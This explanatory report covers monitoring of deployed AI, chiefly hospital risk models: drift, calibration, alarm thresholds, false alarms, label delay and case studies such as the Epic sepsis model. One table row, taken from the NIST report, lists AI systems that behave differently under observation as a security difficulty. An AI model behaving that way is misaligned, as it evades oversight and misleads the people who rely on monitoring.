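# Monitoring AI systems after deployment in medicine and other sectors

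## What it takes to monitor an AI system in use

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI system and its effects after people start using it for real work. Hospitals monitor software that predicts which patients will get worse, banks monitor credit scores, and the developers of robotaxis and chatbots monitor products that the public uses in ways no tester tried. Monitoring complements the tests that a developer runs before release. Those tests take place under controlled conditions, on data from a particular time and place, but circumstances later change. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, a guideline is revised, or the patient population gets older.

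An AI system's performance can decline while the software keeps running. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that accuracy can fall when the data change, even if processor load and memory use, which ordinary software monitoring covers, stay normal. No error message appears, and a risk score computed from bad inputs looks like any other risk score.

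Many hospitals already report monitoring their AI systems. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) describes a US survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health records in 2024. Of those users, 79% said that they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use, including 58% that did so for all or most of their models; another 18% did not know. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and their answers don't show what they measure or what anyone does when the results change.

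It is an open question whether a monitor can protect people the way a guard on a saw does. The guard, which safety engineers call an engineering control, works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a monitor usually produces a number that somebody has to read, believe and act on.

### The parts of a monitoring system

A working monitor needs a signal (the quantity it records), a baseline, a threshold, a display, a responsible person and an action that follows. The radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has all of these. Its staff built the 17 imaging algorithms it uses, which together run over 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staff monitor them.

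One of the algorithms maps nerve-fibre tracts from MRI scans. Its signal is the number of runs each week, and the baseline comes from counts before the current calendar year. The threshold is a pair of control limits, drawn as lines above and below the average on a chart, and any point outside them should be investigated. The display is the chart and a weekly email. One week the count dropped to zero. Team members traced the images back towards the scanner, asked the MRI technologists, and learned that the text description of the scan series had changed. The routing software still looked for the old description, so it sent the algorithm nothing. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team had rewritten the routing rules. This process, in which a signal leads to a decision, a change in the system and further measurement, is a feedback loop.

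An alarm is a reason to investigate, and retraining was not the answer in any of three cases. One algorithm was working but fell to zero runs because it had stopped receiving images. A prostate algorithm also fell to zero runs, and the team retired it because another model was already available for the job. For a third algorithm, the chart showed a jump in radiologists' clicks because a new user had been clicking on the wrong results. The remedy was better teaching material.

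These signals measure use only indirectly. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that run counts overstate use, because the software processes images whose results may go unopened. Clicks understate it, because a radiologist can read a result without clicking.

For accuracy, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the baseline and the threshold as a single inequality. Let *f* be the model, *m* a performance measure, *D*ₜ the cases from the current period and *D*ᵥ the cases from the original validation. The alarm goes off when

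*m*(*f*; *D*ₜ) < *m*(*f*; *D*ᵥ) − δ

where δ is the loss that the hospital will tolerate. If a model scored 0.82 in validation and δ is 0.05, the alarm goes off below 0.77. The formula is trivial and the choice of δ is hard. Set it too small and chance variation in a quiet month triggers alarms; set it too large and patients bear the loss.

An expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator proposes two thresholds, one for warning and one for action. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, tie both to the clinical stakes: a screening tool can tolerate some extra false alarms, while in triage even a small rise in missed cases is dangerous. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists the actions as investigation, escalation, temporary suspension and a supervised update, with retraining only after somebody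 has found the cause. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* calls for a written plan before the system goes live that covers all this, names those responsible and sets the conditions for rolling back or retiring the model.

Responsibility for evaluating an AI system is often shared. Among the hospitals that Chang and colleagues describe, 74% named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. A dedicated committee was the most common answer (66%) and IT staff the least common (41%). Having more evaluators may well help, but the survey does not show which of them can switch a model off.

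### One prediction, from input to outcome

Suppose that on the day a patient goes home, a hospital's software estimates the risk that she will be back within 30 days. It uses her age, blood results and medicines, and returns 22%. A nurse looks at the number and decides whether to phone her. A month later the hospital can find out whether she came back.

Staff can measure the inputs within minutes by counting missing fields, late laboratory results and values outside the usual range. They can collect this operational telemetry (records of how the system runs) without knowing what later happened to the patient. Mayo's alerts, for instance, go off when a new scanner model appears in the data.

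The next thing to monitor is the system's output. One score of 22% means little, but after some days or weeks there are enough scores to compare their distribution with that of an earlier period. Guan and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring. It is quick but ambiguous, since the average score may have risen because a laboratory changed its units or because patients were sicker in winter.

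The nurse's decision also produces data, often on the same day. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests tracking the number of alerts per clinician, how often staff acknowledge, override or escalate them, and the time to action, with overrides broken down by role and seniority. If senior doctors override most alerts and junior doctors accept most, the alerts may be poor, or the juniors may be relying on them too much. Overrides measure clinicians' opinion of the output rather than its accuracy.

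Checking whether a prediction was right requires a label, which is the later outcome or, where there is one, the correct answer. The wait for it is called the label delay. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the delay is at least 30 days plus the time the hospital takes to process its records. If the prediction prompted a nurse to call the patient and the call prevented a readmission, the prediction also changed its own label, which is known as a performative effect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. A ward with ten readmissions a month would need ten to twenty months to collect that many.

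So the only direct signal arrives later than the indirect ones. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a system that handles 300 cases a day while the data changes over 20 steps of 500 cases, about 33 days in all. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the condition, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A detector that used labels lagged by several steps when the labels came a week late, and never fired within the 33 days when they came a month or a year late. The one-year result was inevitable, since no labels could arrive in that time. The failure of the label-free monitors is more worrying, though it comes from a single simulation.

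### Two kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the data a system receives. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation of an AI system for breast screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. The system's rate of recalling women for further tests tripled, although the model itself had not changed. Input drift can also be harmless. A model trained on elderly patients may still perform well in a younger population if the same findings indicate the same disease.

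Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A patient can now be diagnosed with the same test results that fell below the threshold last year. Her inputs have not changed, so a monitor on the inputs gives no warning, and the model keeps applying the old definition.

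The two causes are hard to tell apart in practice because either can lower accuracy and both can occur at once. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first establishing whether performance has really fallen, then looking for changes in the patients and the measuring equipment, and finally checking whether the definition of the outcome has changed. They say that working out how much each cause contributed to a decline remains an open problem. The speed of a decline is a clue to its cause, since the effects of a new device or guideline can appear within days or weeks, while a demographic change may take five to ten years.

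How often models degrade is uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but cautions that this figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Accuracy has two sides, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases. If one of two patients goes on to have a heart attack, a model that discriminates well will usually have given her the higher score beforehand. The usual measure is the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

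Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If her model overestimates the risk, she will suggest many needless biopsies, no matter how well it ranks her patients by risk.

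For example, a hypothetical model sorts 1,000 surgical patients a year into three groups by their risk of a complication. Surgery gets safer between year 1 and year 5, and nobody changes the model.

| Group | Predicted risk | Year 1: complications / patients | Year 5: complications / patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 20 / 500 (4%) | 10 / 550 (1.8%) |
| Medium | 20% | 60 / 300 (20%) | 30 / 300 (10%) |
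| High | 60% | 120 / 200 (60%) | 60 / 150 (40%) |
| All | | 200 (model predicts 200) | 100 (model predicts 172) |

In year 1 the model's predicted probabilities are exactly right. In year 5 it predicts 172 complications, but only 100 occur. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.825 in both years. In each year, 60% of the patients with complications come from the high-risk group, 30% from the medium and 10% from the low, while the shares for patients without complications are 10%, 30% and 60%. The AUROC depends only on these shares, so it doesn't change. If surgeons give a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, 300 medium-risk patients a year will keep receiving it even though their real risk has fallen to 10%.

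Something very similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic, a measure of discrimination, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A surgical unit that tracked only discrimination would therefore have seen little sign that the model had come to overstate the risk of death by a factor of nearly three. They note that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination across places and over time.

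### The NIST catalogue of difficulties

Everything so far concerns a model that makes one kind of prediction. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to map the rest of the field. The report, published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. It is mainly about generative AI, but the categories fit a hospital model well enough.

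| Category | What it covers, with a hospital example | A difficulty from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended: calibration of a risk score | Few trustworthy labels; no agreed baselines or thresholds |
| Operations | Whether the service stays steady: late laboratory data | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact: overrides | Little research on feedback between users and systems |
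| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse: tampering with inputs | Systems that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and standards: device rules | A complicated and shifting set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people: unequal access to care | Incident logs that miss harm spread over many people |

For the report, NIST staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the practitioners' remarks than of the excerpts, while security made up a larger share of the excerpts.

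Many of the complaints concern the basic parts of a monitor. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure. They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, wanted thresholds for triggering a review, and did not know what the plan was for handling a detected anomaly or who had the authority to act on it. Others mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the lack of any incentive to report incidents.

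Rao and colleagues present their work as a catalogue of challenges. They tested no monitoring method, and they describe validated methods as still "nascent". They listed gaps that a participant or a paper had raised, so the list is decent evidence that practitioners struggle with these gaps but weak evidence of how much harm the gaps cause.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review of clinical AI, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited. Nirujan and colleagues examined 44 studies from several sectors and found many designs and prototypes but far fewer evaluations in realistic use. The mechanisms in those studies rarely formed a closed loop in which a signal reached an accountable person and led to a correction.

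The problem in the last row of the table may be the hardest to fix. Rao and colleagues, drawing on the literature, ask how an incident report could capture harm that falls on thousands of people but that none of them can observe individually. Such a failure is diffuse, meaning that it is visible in the aggregate but rarely in any single case. Suppose the readmission score is three percentage points too low for everyone, and some patients don't get a phone call as a result. Each patient who comes back might have come back anyway, so nobody has an incident to report. The error appears only when someone adds up the predictions and compares the total with the actual number of readmissions.

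## Hospital risk models: which signals showed a decline

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared predictions with outcomes for four AI systems over 18 to 24 months after each entered routine care at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained the models or altered their inputs, thresholds or purpose during that time, so any decline had to come from changes in the conditions around them.

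System A estimated a ward patient's risk of moving to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict whether a patient would have an adverse outcome within 30 days. Together, the four systems made about 1.8 million predictions.

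| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

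The calibration slope compares the spread of the predicted risks with the spread of the real ones, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so patients with high and low scores differ less in real risk than the model predicts. The calibration intercept is 0 in a well-calibrated model and moves away from 0 when the predictions are generally too high or too low.

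All four systems got worse on both measures. In System A, the AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. The two measures are on different scales, so it is fairer to consider their margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC in those months (0.79 to 0.82) overlapped the interval from validation (0.81 to 0.83), but the intervals for the slope (0.82 to 0.94, against 0.97 to 1.05) did not overlap. The drop in the slope was therefore good reason to investigate when the drop in the AUROC could still have been chance variation.

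Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates earlier and more consistently than discrimination. The data for Systems A, B and C support this, and on average across the systems the order stayed the same when Kopanitsa defined the early period as three or nine months instead of six. System D fits the conclusion less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.07, more than any other system's, while the interval for its calibration slope in the first six months still included 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have been slow to notice System D's decline.

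### What a slope of 0.71 means for a patient

For System A's later period, Kopanitsa reports a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both come from a single fit, they convert any predicted risk into a real one:

logit(real risk) = −0.36 + 0.71 × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A patient with a predicted risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and the logarithm of those odds is −2.94. Multiplying by 0.71 and subtracting 0.36 gives −2.45, which corresponds to an actual risk of about 8%. By the same calculation, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to an actual risk of about 28%, and a predicted 70% to about 56%. Predicted and actual risk are equal at around 22%.

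Errors like these matter most where a threshold triggers an action. System A produced a list of patients for the ward team to review. Suppose the list includes everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. A predicted 7% now corresponds to a real risk of 10%, so patients who score between 7% and 10% should be on the list but are not. The ward team would probably not notice, because the patients at the top of the list are still the sickest.

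Kopanitsa does not state whether the intercept and slope came from a single fit. Statisticians often estimate the intercept separately, holding the slope at 1. In that case, an intercept of −0.36 would mean that System A's predictions were too high on average, and the ward would tend to review too many patients. If the two were fitted together, the predictions are too low for every patient with a predicted risk below 22%. That is probably most patients, since only about 9% of the predictions were followed by a transfer to intensive care. The ward would then tend to overlook patients. Whoever sets up a calibration monitor should record which method it uses.

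### Missing inputs tracked the decline better than demographics

Kopanitsa looked at which other signals changed in the months when calibration got worse. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. Zero means the signal had no association with the calibration slope, and a more negative number means a rise in the signal was more strongly associated with a fall in the slope. Coefficients in brackets have confidence intervals that include zero.

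| Signal | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | (−0.08) | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | (−0.07) | (−0.08) |
| Change in patient demographics | (−0.05) | (−0.04) | (−0.03) | (−0.06) |
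| Alert acknowledgements and overrides | (−0.07) | (−0.06) | no data | no data |

A monitor that checked only whether the patients had changed would have been nearly useless here. Overrides were little more useful, at least in the two systems that recorded them. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and form fields that staff had not yet completed. In Systems C and D, they were late laboratory results and incomplete image measurements.

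Late data can spoil a prediction, as in an intensive care unit in Bern. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields, including the model's version, its user, its inputs and outputs, and, where possible, what later happened to the patient. The researchers used MedLog in Bern to log BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure and recalculates its scores every five minutes. The 114-day pilot produced 223,840 records on 212 patients.

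BEACON's inputs include lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, and who should therefore have had high scores. Their average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The researchers attribute this to the model having partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so it predicted lower risk when the last test was old. A clinician who saw the score fall could easily have thought the patient was recovering.

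Researchers had looked for this effect before the model went into use and found it to be minor. But they had excluded the moments when a lactate or blood-pressure measurement was missing, which is when the effect is strongest. Measuring the age of each input requires no labels, and in Bern it would have revealed the problem.

The evidence from Kopanitsa's study is limited. The study has one author and covers one organisation, the systems are anonymous, and access to the data is restricted. Each system supplies at most about 24 monthly values, which is few for a regression on several signals. Two quantities that both rise gradually over two years will also correlate whether or not one affects the other. The pooled analysis helps with this problem by including time as a separate term. Missing inputs kept their negative association with the slope in all 12 versions of the regression that Kopanitsa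 tried, while demographics had the expected sign in only 6. These are still associations, and Kopanitsa presents them as such.

The choice of systems may exaggerate the decline, because Kopanitsa left out any system that staff had retrained or given a new threshold. The outcomes are also open to question, because staff may have changed them by acting on the predictions. Kopanitsa mentions this performative effect but did not model it.

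The evidence that operational telemetry gives early warning is weaker than the evidence that it tracks the decline. Kopanitsa writes that missing inputs and delays changed before calibration or together with it, and a signal that changes at the same time as calibration is useful only if labels arrive slowly. System A made more than 50,000 predictions a month and its labels typically arrived within one to three days, so its owners could have checked calibration directly. The case for telemetry is stronger in System C, where a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. The study also sets no alarm threshold, so it does not show how often a rise in missing inputs would have been a false alarm.

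### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, had almost the reverse experience when an input changed but its model's predictions barely moved. The model uses 48 inputs to estimate whether a chronically ill patient will need hospital care in the next year. Nurses follow up with patients every six months to two years, and the model is used to help decide who has priority. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018 and early 2019, tested it on the following year's data, and set up a monitor for the model's inputs.

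In mid-2023 the monitor flagged a shift in one input, the patient's most recent value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged cells. Staff traced the shift to March of that year, when Clalit had switched centrally to a new LDH test kit. Noori and colleagues report that the values kept drifting for the next 18 months. This would be expected, because the input records the last available result, which changes only when a patient is tested again.

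To measure the shift's effect on the predictions, Noori and colleagues ran the model retrospectively at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the shifted LDH values and once with corrected ones. After 18 months, the two risk scores differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. For the remaining patients, the difference was at most 0.1 points, such as 20% versus 20.1%, which could affect a patient's priority only if another patient had almost the same score.

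Noori and colleagues say that even small drifts like this could lead to clinically meaningful errors. That may be true, but the simulation compared scores only with other scores, not with hospital admissions, so its results don't show whether the model became less accurate. Their claim that the same change in a more important input could have affected the predictions is better supported. The monitor detected the change in the data, as intended, but Clalit needed a separate analysis to find out whether the change mattered.

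An earlier problem at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, involved both kinds of change. Penn Medicine used a model to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months, so that their doctors would talk with them about the care they wanted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, patients had fewer laboratory tests. Ravi Parikh and colleagues later found that the model had become persistently worse at identifying high-risk patients, although its overall discrimination and calibration had not fallen much. They suggested that the drop in testing had contributed. A chart of the AUROC would have given little warning, but a weekly count of laboratory tests or flagged patients might have prompted somebody to investigate.

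### Testing for changed data and testing for lost accuracy

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a position paper about predictive models, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a hospital needs two separate statistical tests. They start from a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

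The test for changed data compares the distribution of cases before release, *p*₀, with the distribution afterwards, *p*₁:

no change: *p*₀ = *p*₁  
change: *p*₀ ≠ *p*₁

The test for lost accuracy compares the model's performance in the two periods, *M*₀ and *M*₁, and allows for a tolerable loss τ:

acceptable: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ  
unacceptable: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can check whether the distribution of a single input, such as LDH, has changed between two periods. For every possible value, it compares the share of patients at or below that value in each period, then finds the largest gap. (Banks often measure the change with the population stability index instead.) Dolin and colleagues warn that such tests can lose power when comparing many inputs at once.

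The test for changed data has no tolerance for small differences, so with enough patients it will detect ones too small to matter. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 64.0 to 64.3 years, an increase of less than four months, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With 50,000 patients in each period, the difference is more than three standard errors and the p-value is about 0.002, so the test correctly detects that the patients are older.

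The test for lost accuracy needs labelled cases, and it usually has too few. Suppose a model caught 80% of deteriorating patients in validation, and the hospital will tolerate a loss of five percentage points. This month 100 patients deteriorated and the model caught 70 of them. That is five points below the 75% the hospital will accept, but with 100 patients the standard error is about 4.6 points, so the test does not reject the hypothesis of no unacceptable loss. It would reject it if the model had caught 280 of 400. Under Dolin and colleagues' decision rule, the hospital "accepts" this hypothesis whenever the test fails to reject it. This is dangerous when there are few labels, because a monitor with ten labelled cases will almost never detect a problem.

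Both tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent, and hospital predictions often aren't. System A made about 12 predictions per patient. If a test counts those as 12 patients, chance differences will look significant. To avoid this, Noori and colleagues resampled whole patients when they calculated their margins of error, and a routine monitor would need to do something similar.

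Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for changed data first, and testing for lost accuracy only if the first test finds a change. This requires fewer labels, but a narrow first test can keep the second from running. If System A's owners had tested only for changes in demographics, they might never have checked accuracy. Dolin and colleagues also include a first-stage test for concept drift, which compares inputs and outcomes together, but that test has to wait for labels as well.

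Counting missing fields would not solve this either, because concept drift can leave the inputs complete and looking normal. The simulated drift in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* exposed weaknesses in a classifier that standard statistical monitors did not detect. The simulation uses equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes, with coefficients fitted to a mental health survey of technology workers. To create drift, the researchers multiply a chosen coefficient β by (1 + δ), so a δ of −0.35 makes that relation 35% weaker.

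The survey data differ greatly from hospital records, and the equations assume linear relations, so the results may not carry over to hospitals. Before release, a developer can still increase δ step by step to find the model's breaking point, which is the smallest change in a given relation that pushes performance below an acceptable level. If the breaking point is close to zero for the link between, say, a blood test and a diagnosis, the hospital knows it should pay for labels to check that link.

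Kopanitsa's study and the simulation can be reconciled because they involved different problems with the data. In the hospital systems, the decline accompanied late or missing data, which telemetry records. In the simulation, all the data arrived on time, but its meaning had changed.

### Fifty tests and a false alarm

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Over 50 weekly tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the average number is 2.5.

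The arithmetic is the same for 50 tests on a single day. Clalit's model has 48 inputs, and testing each of them at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms per round. Because the inputs are related to each other, the false alarms would tend to cluster in some rounds, leaving more rounds with none, but the average would stay the same.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each is run at the 0.1% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. However, this makes real changes harder to detect. If a change shifts a test result by 2.5 standard errors, the test would catch it about 71% of the time at the 5% level but about 21% of the time at the 0.1% level.

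Dolin and colleagues prefer methods that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. If a hospital sets that rate at 10% and investigates 20 alarms, it should expect about two to be false. This rate is probably closer to what a hospital wants to know, since the main burden of an alarm is the time somebody spends investigating it.

The Bern pilot produced one such doubtful alarm. Over the whole pilot, BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. Noori and colleagues tracked the gap over consecutive 18-day periods with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up deviations from a baseline so that even a small change will eventually cross a limit if it persists. In one period the gap jumped to 0.31. The running sum reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues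 think the spike came from the small number of patients in individual periods. The limit was also uncertain, because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods. The overall gap between men and women remains, and it deserves attention whether or not the chart signals a change.

Running fewer tests reduces false alarms, but averages can hide serious errors in small groups. The Mount Sinai hospital group in New York uses a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Over eight months, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million of its predictions. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, and 58.5% did not. At all other times of day, it predicted too many absences. The evening clinics had a different mix of services, with women's health making up 42% of appointments, compared with 6% at other times. Evening appointments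 accounted for only 2,122 predictions, or 0.07%, so their error moved the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points. Only a separate check on evening appointments would find it. A hospital that wants such checks for every clinic, age group and time of day will soon have far more than 50 tests.

### Making a few labels go further

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tackle the shortage of labels and the problem of repeated testing together. Their method uses a helper model that guesses the label of every case. It then uses the few cases with real labels to work out how far the guesses are off. For one period, the estimated error of the deployed model is

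R̂ = (η/*N*) Σⱼ ℓ(*f*(*x̃*ⱼ), *ỹ*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) − η ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ)]

The first sum runs over *N* cases without labels and the second over *n* cases with labels. *f* is the deployed model, *y* a real label and *ỹ* a guessed one. The loss ℓ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

Suppose that η is 1 and that a hospital has 1,000 unlabelled cases and 100 labelled ones. The deployed model disagrees with the helper's guess in 120 of the unlabelled cases, for an estimated error rate of 12%. In the labelled cases, it disagrees with the helper's guess 11 times but with the real label 18 times. Using the guesses therefore understates the error rate by seven percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%.

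The labels alone would have given 18%, so the helper hardly changes the estimate but makes it more precise. If 10 of the 18 real errors are among the 11 that the helper flagged, the standard error falls from 3.8 percentage points to 3.1. Without the helper, the hospital would have needed about 154 labels for the same precision.

A bad helper does less damage than one might fear. Because the correction uses real labels, the estimate is right on average however poor the guesses are. Poor guesses do make it noisier, and the method adjusts η to limit this, using only past data. The best value is

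η* = Cov(real loss, guessed loss) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(guessed loss)]

If the guessed losses are unrelated to the real ones, the covariance is zero, so η is zero and the formula reduces to the average over the labelled cases.

The alarm rule looks at the average error since monitoring began. It goes off when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance:

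*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε

Zhang and colleagues construct the lower bound to hold at all time steps simultaneously, so a hospital could check it daily without adding to the risk of a false alarm. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. In most of their experiments, that level was 25% for the entire run, which is lenient but much lower than the 92% chance of a false alarm after 50 ordinary tests.

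Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised the alarm at around step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases did so at around step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm. When they monitored a language model that answered exam-style questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised the alarm at around step 500 and the labelled-only monitor at around step 530. Alarms came sooner with a stronger helper model. With adaptive weights, they took about 450 steps on average with GPT-4.1 as the helper and about 509 with the smallest model they tried.

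These improvements are useful but modest. Most of the delay remained, and none of the experiments used patient records. A long-run average also creates a problem for a hospital because it responds slowly to a decline. If a model's error rate were 10% for 50 weeks and 20% afterward, with a tolerance of five percentage points, the average since the start would not pass 15% until another 50 weeks had gone by, even if the hospital knew every label at once. The hospital could restart the average every few months, but the guarantee against false alarms covers a single run, and each restart begins a new one.

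The method also requires the labelled cases to be drawn at random from the same patient population as the unlabelled ones. Hospitals rarely get their labels that way. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients the model flagged, the labelled cases will show how often it raises false alarms, but the correction will leave out most of the cancers it missed. To use the method properly, a hospital would have to pick some patients at random, including ones with low scores, and establish their diagnoses.

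## Sepsis alerts that change the outcome they predict

Performative effects can make a sepsis model look either worse or better than it is. If a doctor treats a patient in time because of a warning, the patient may never become ill enough to be counted as having sepsis, and the warning will look like a false alarm. But if the hospital counts antibiotics as evidence of sepsis, a warning that leads the doctor to prescribe them will look correct even if the patient never had an infection.

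Researchers have studied the Epic Sepsis Model more closely than most such systems. It runs inside the electronic health records sold by Epic Systems, a US company. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

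### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what it described as the first independent validation. The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded patients in the few units already receiving live alerts because the alerts could have biased the results.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics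 in time, the group an alert was most likely to help.

Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Epic's director of nursing also defended the number of alerts. She said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older set of screening criteria. That comparison doesn't show how many of the model's alerts were useful.

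Timing mattered at least as much as the definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time using only the scores from before a certain point:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
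| Scores from before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 |

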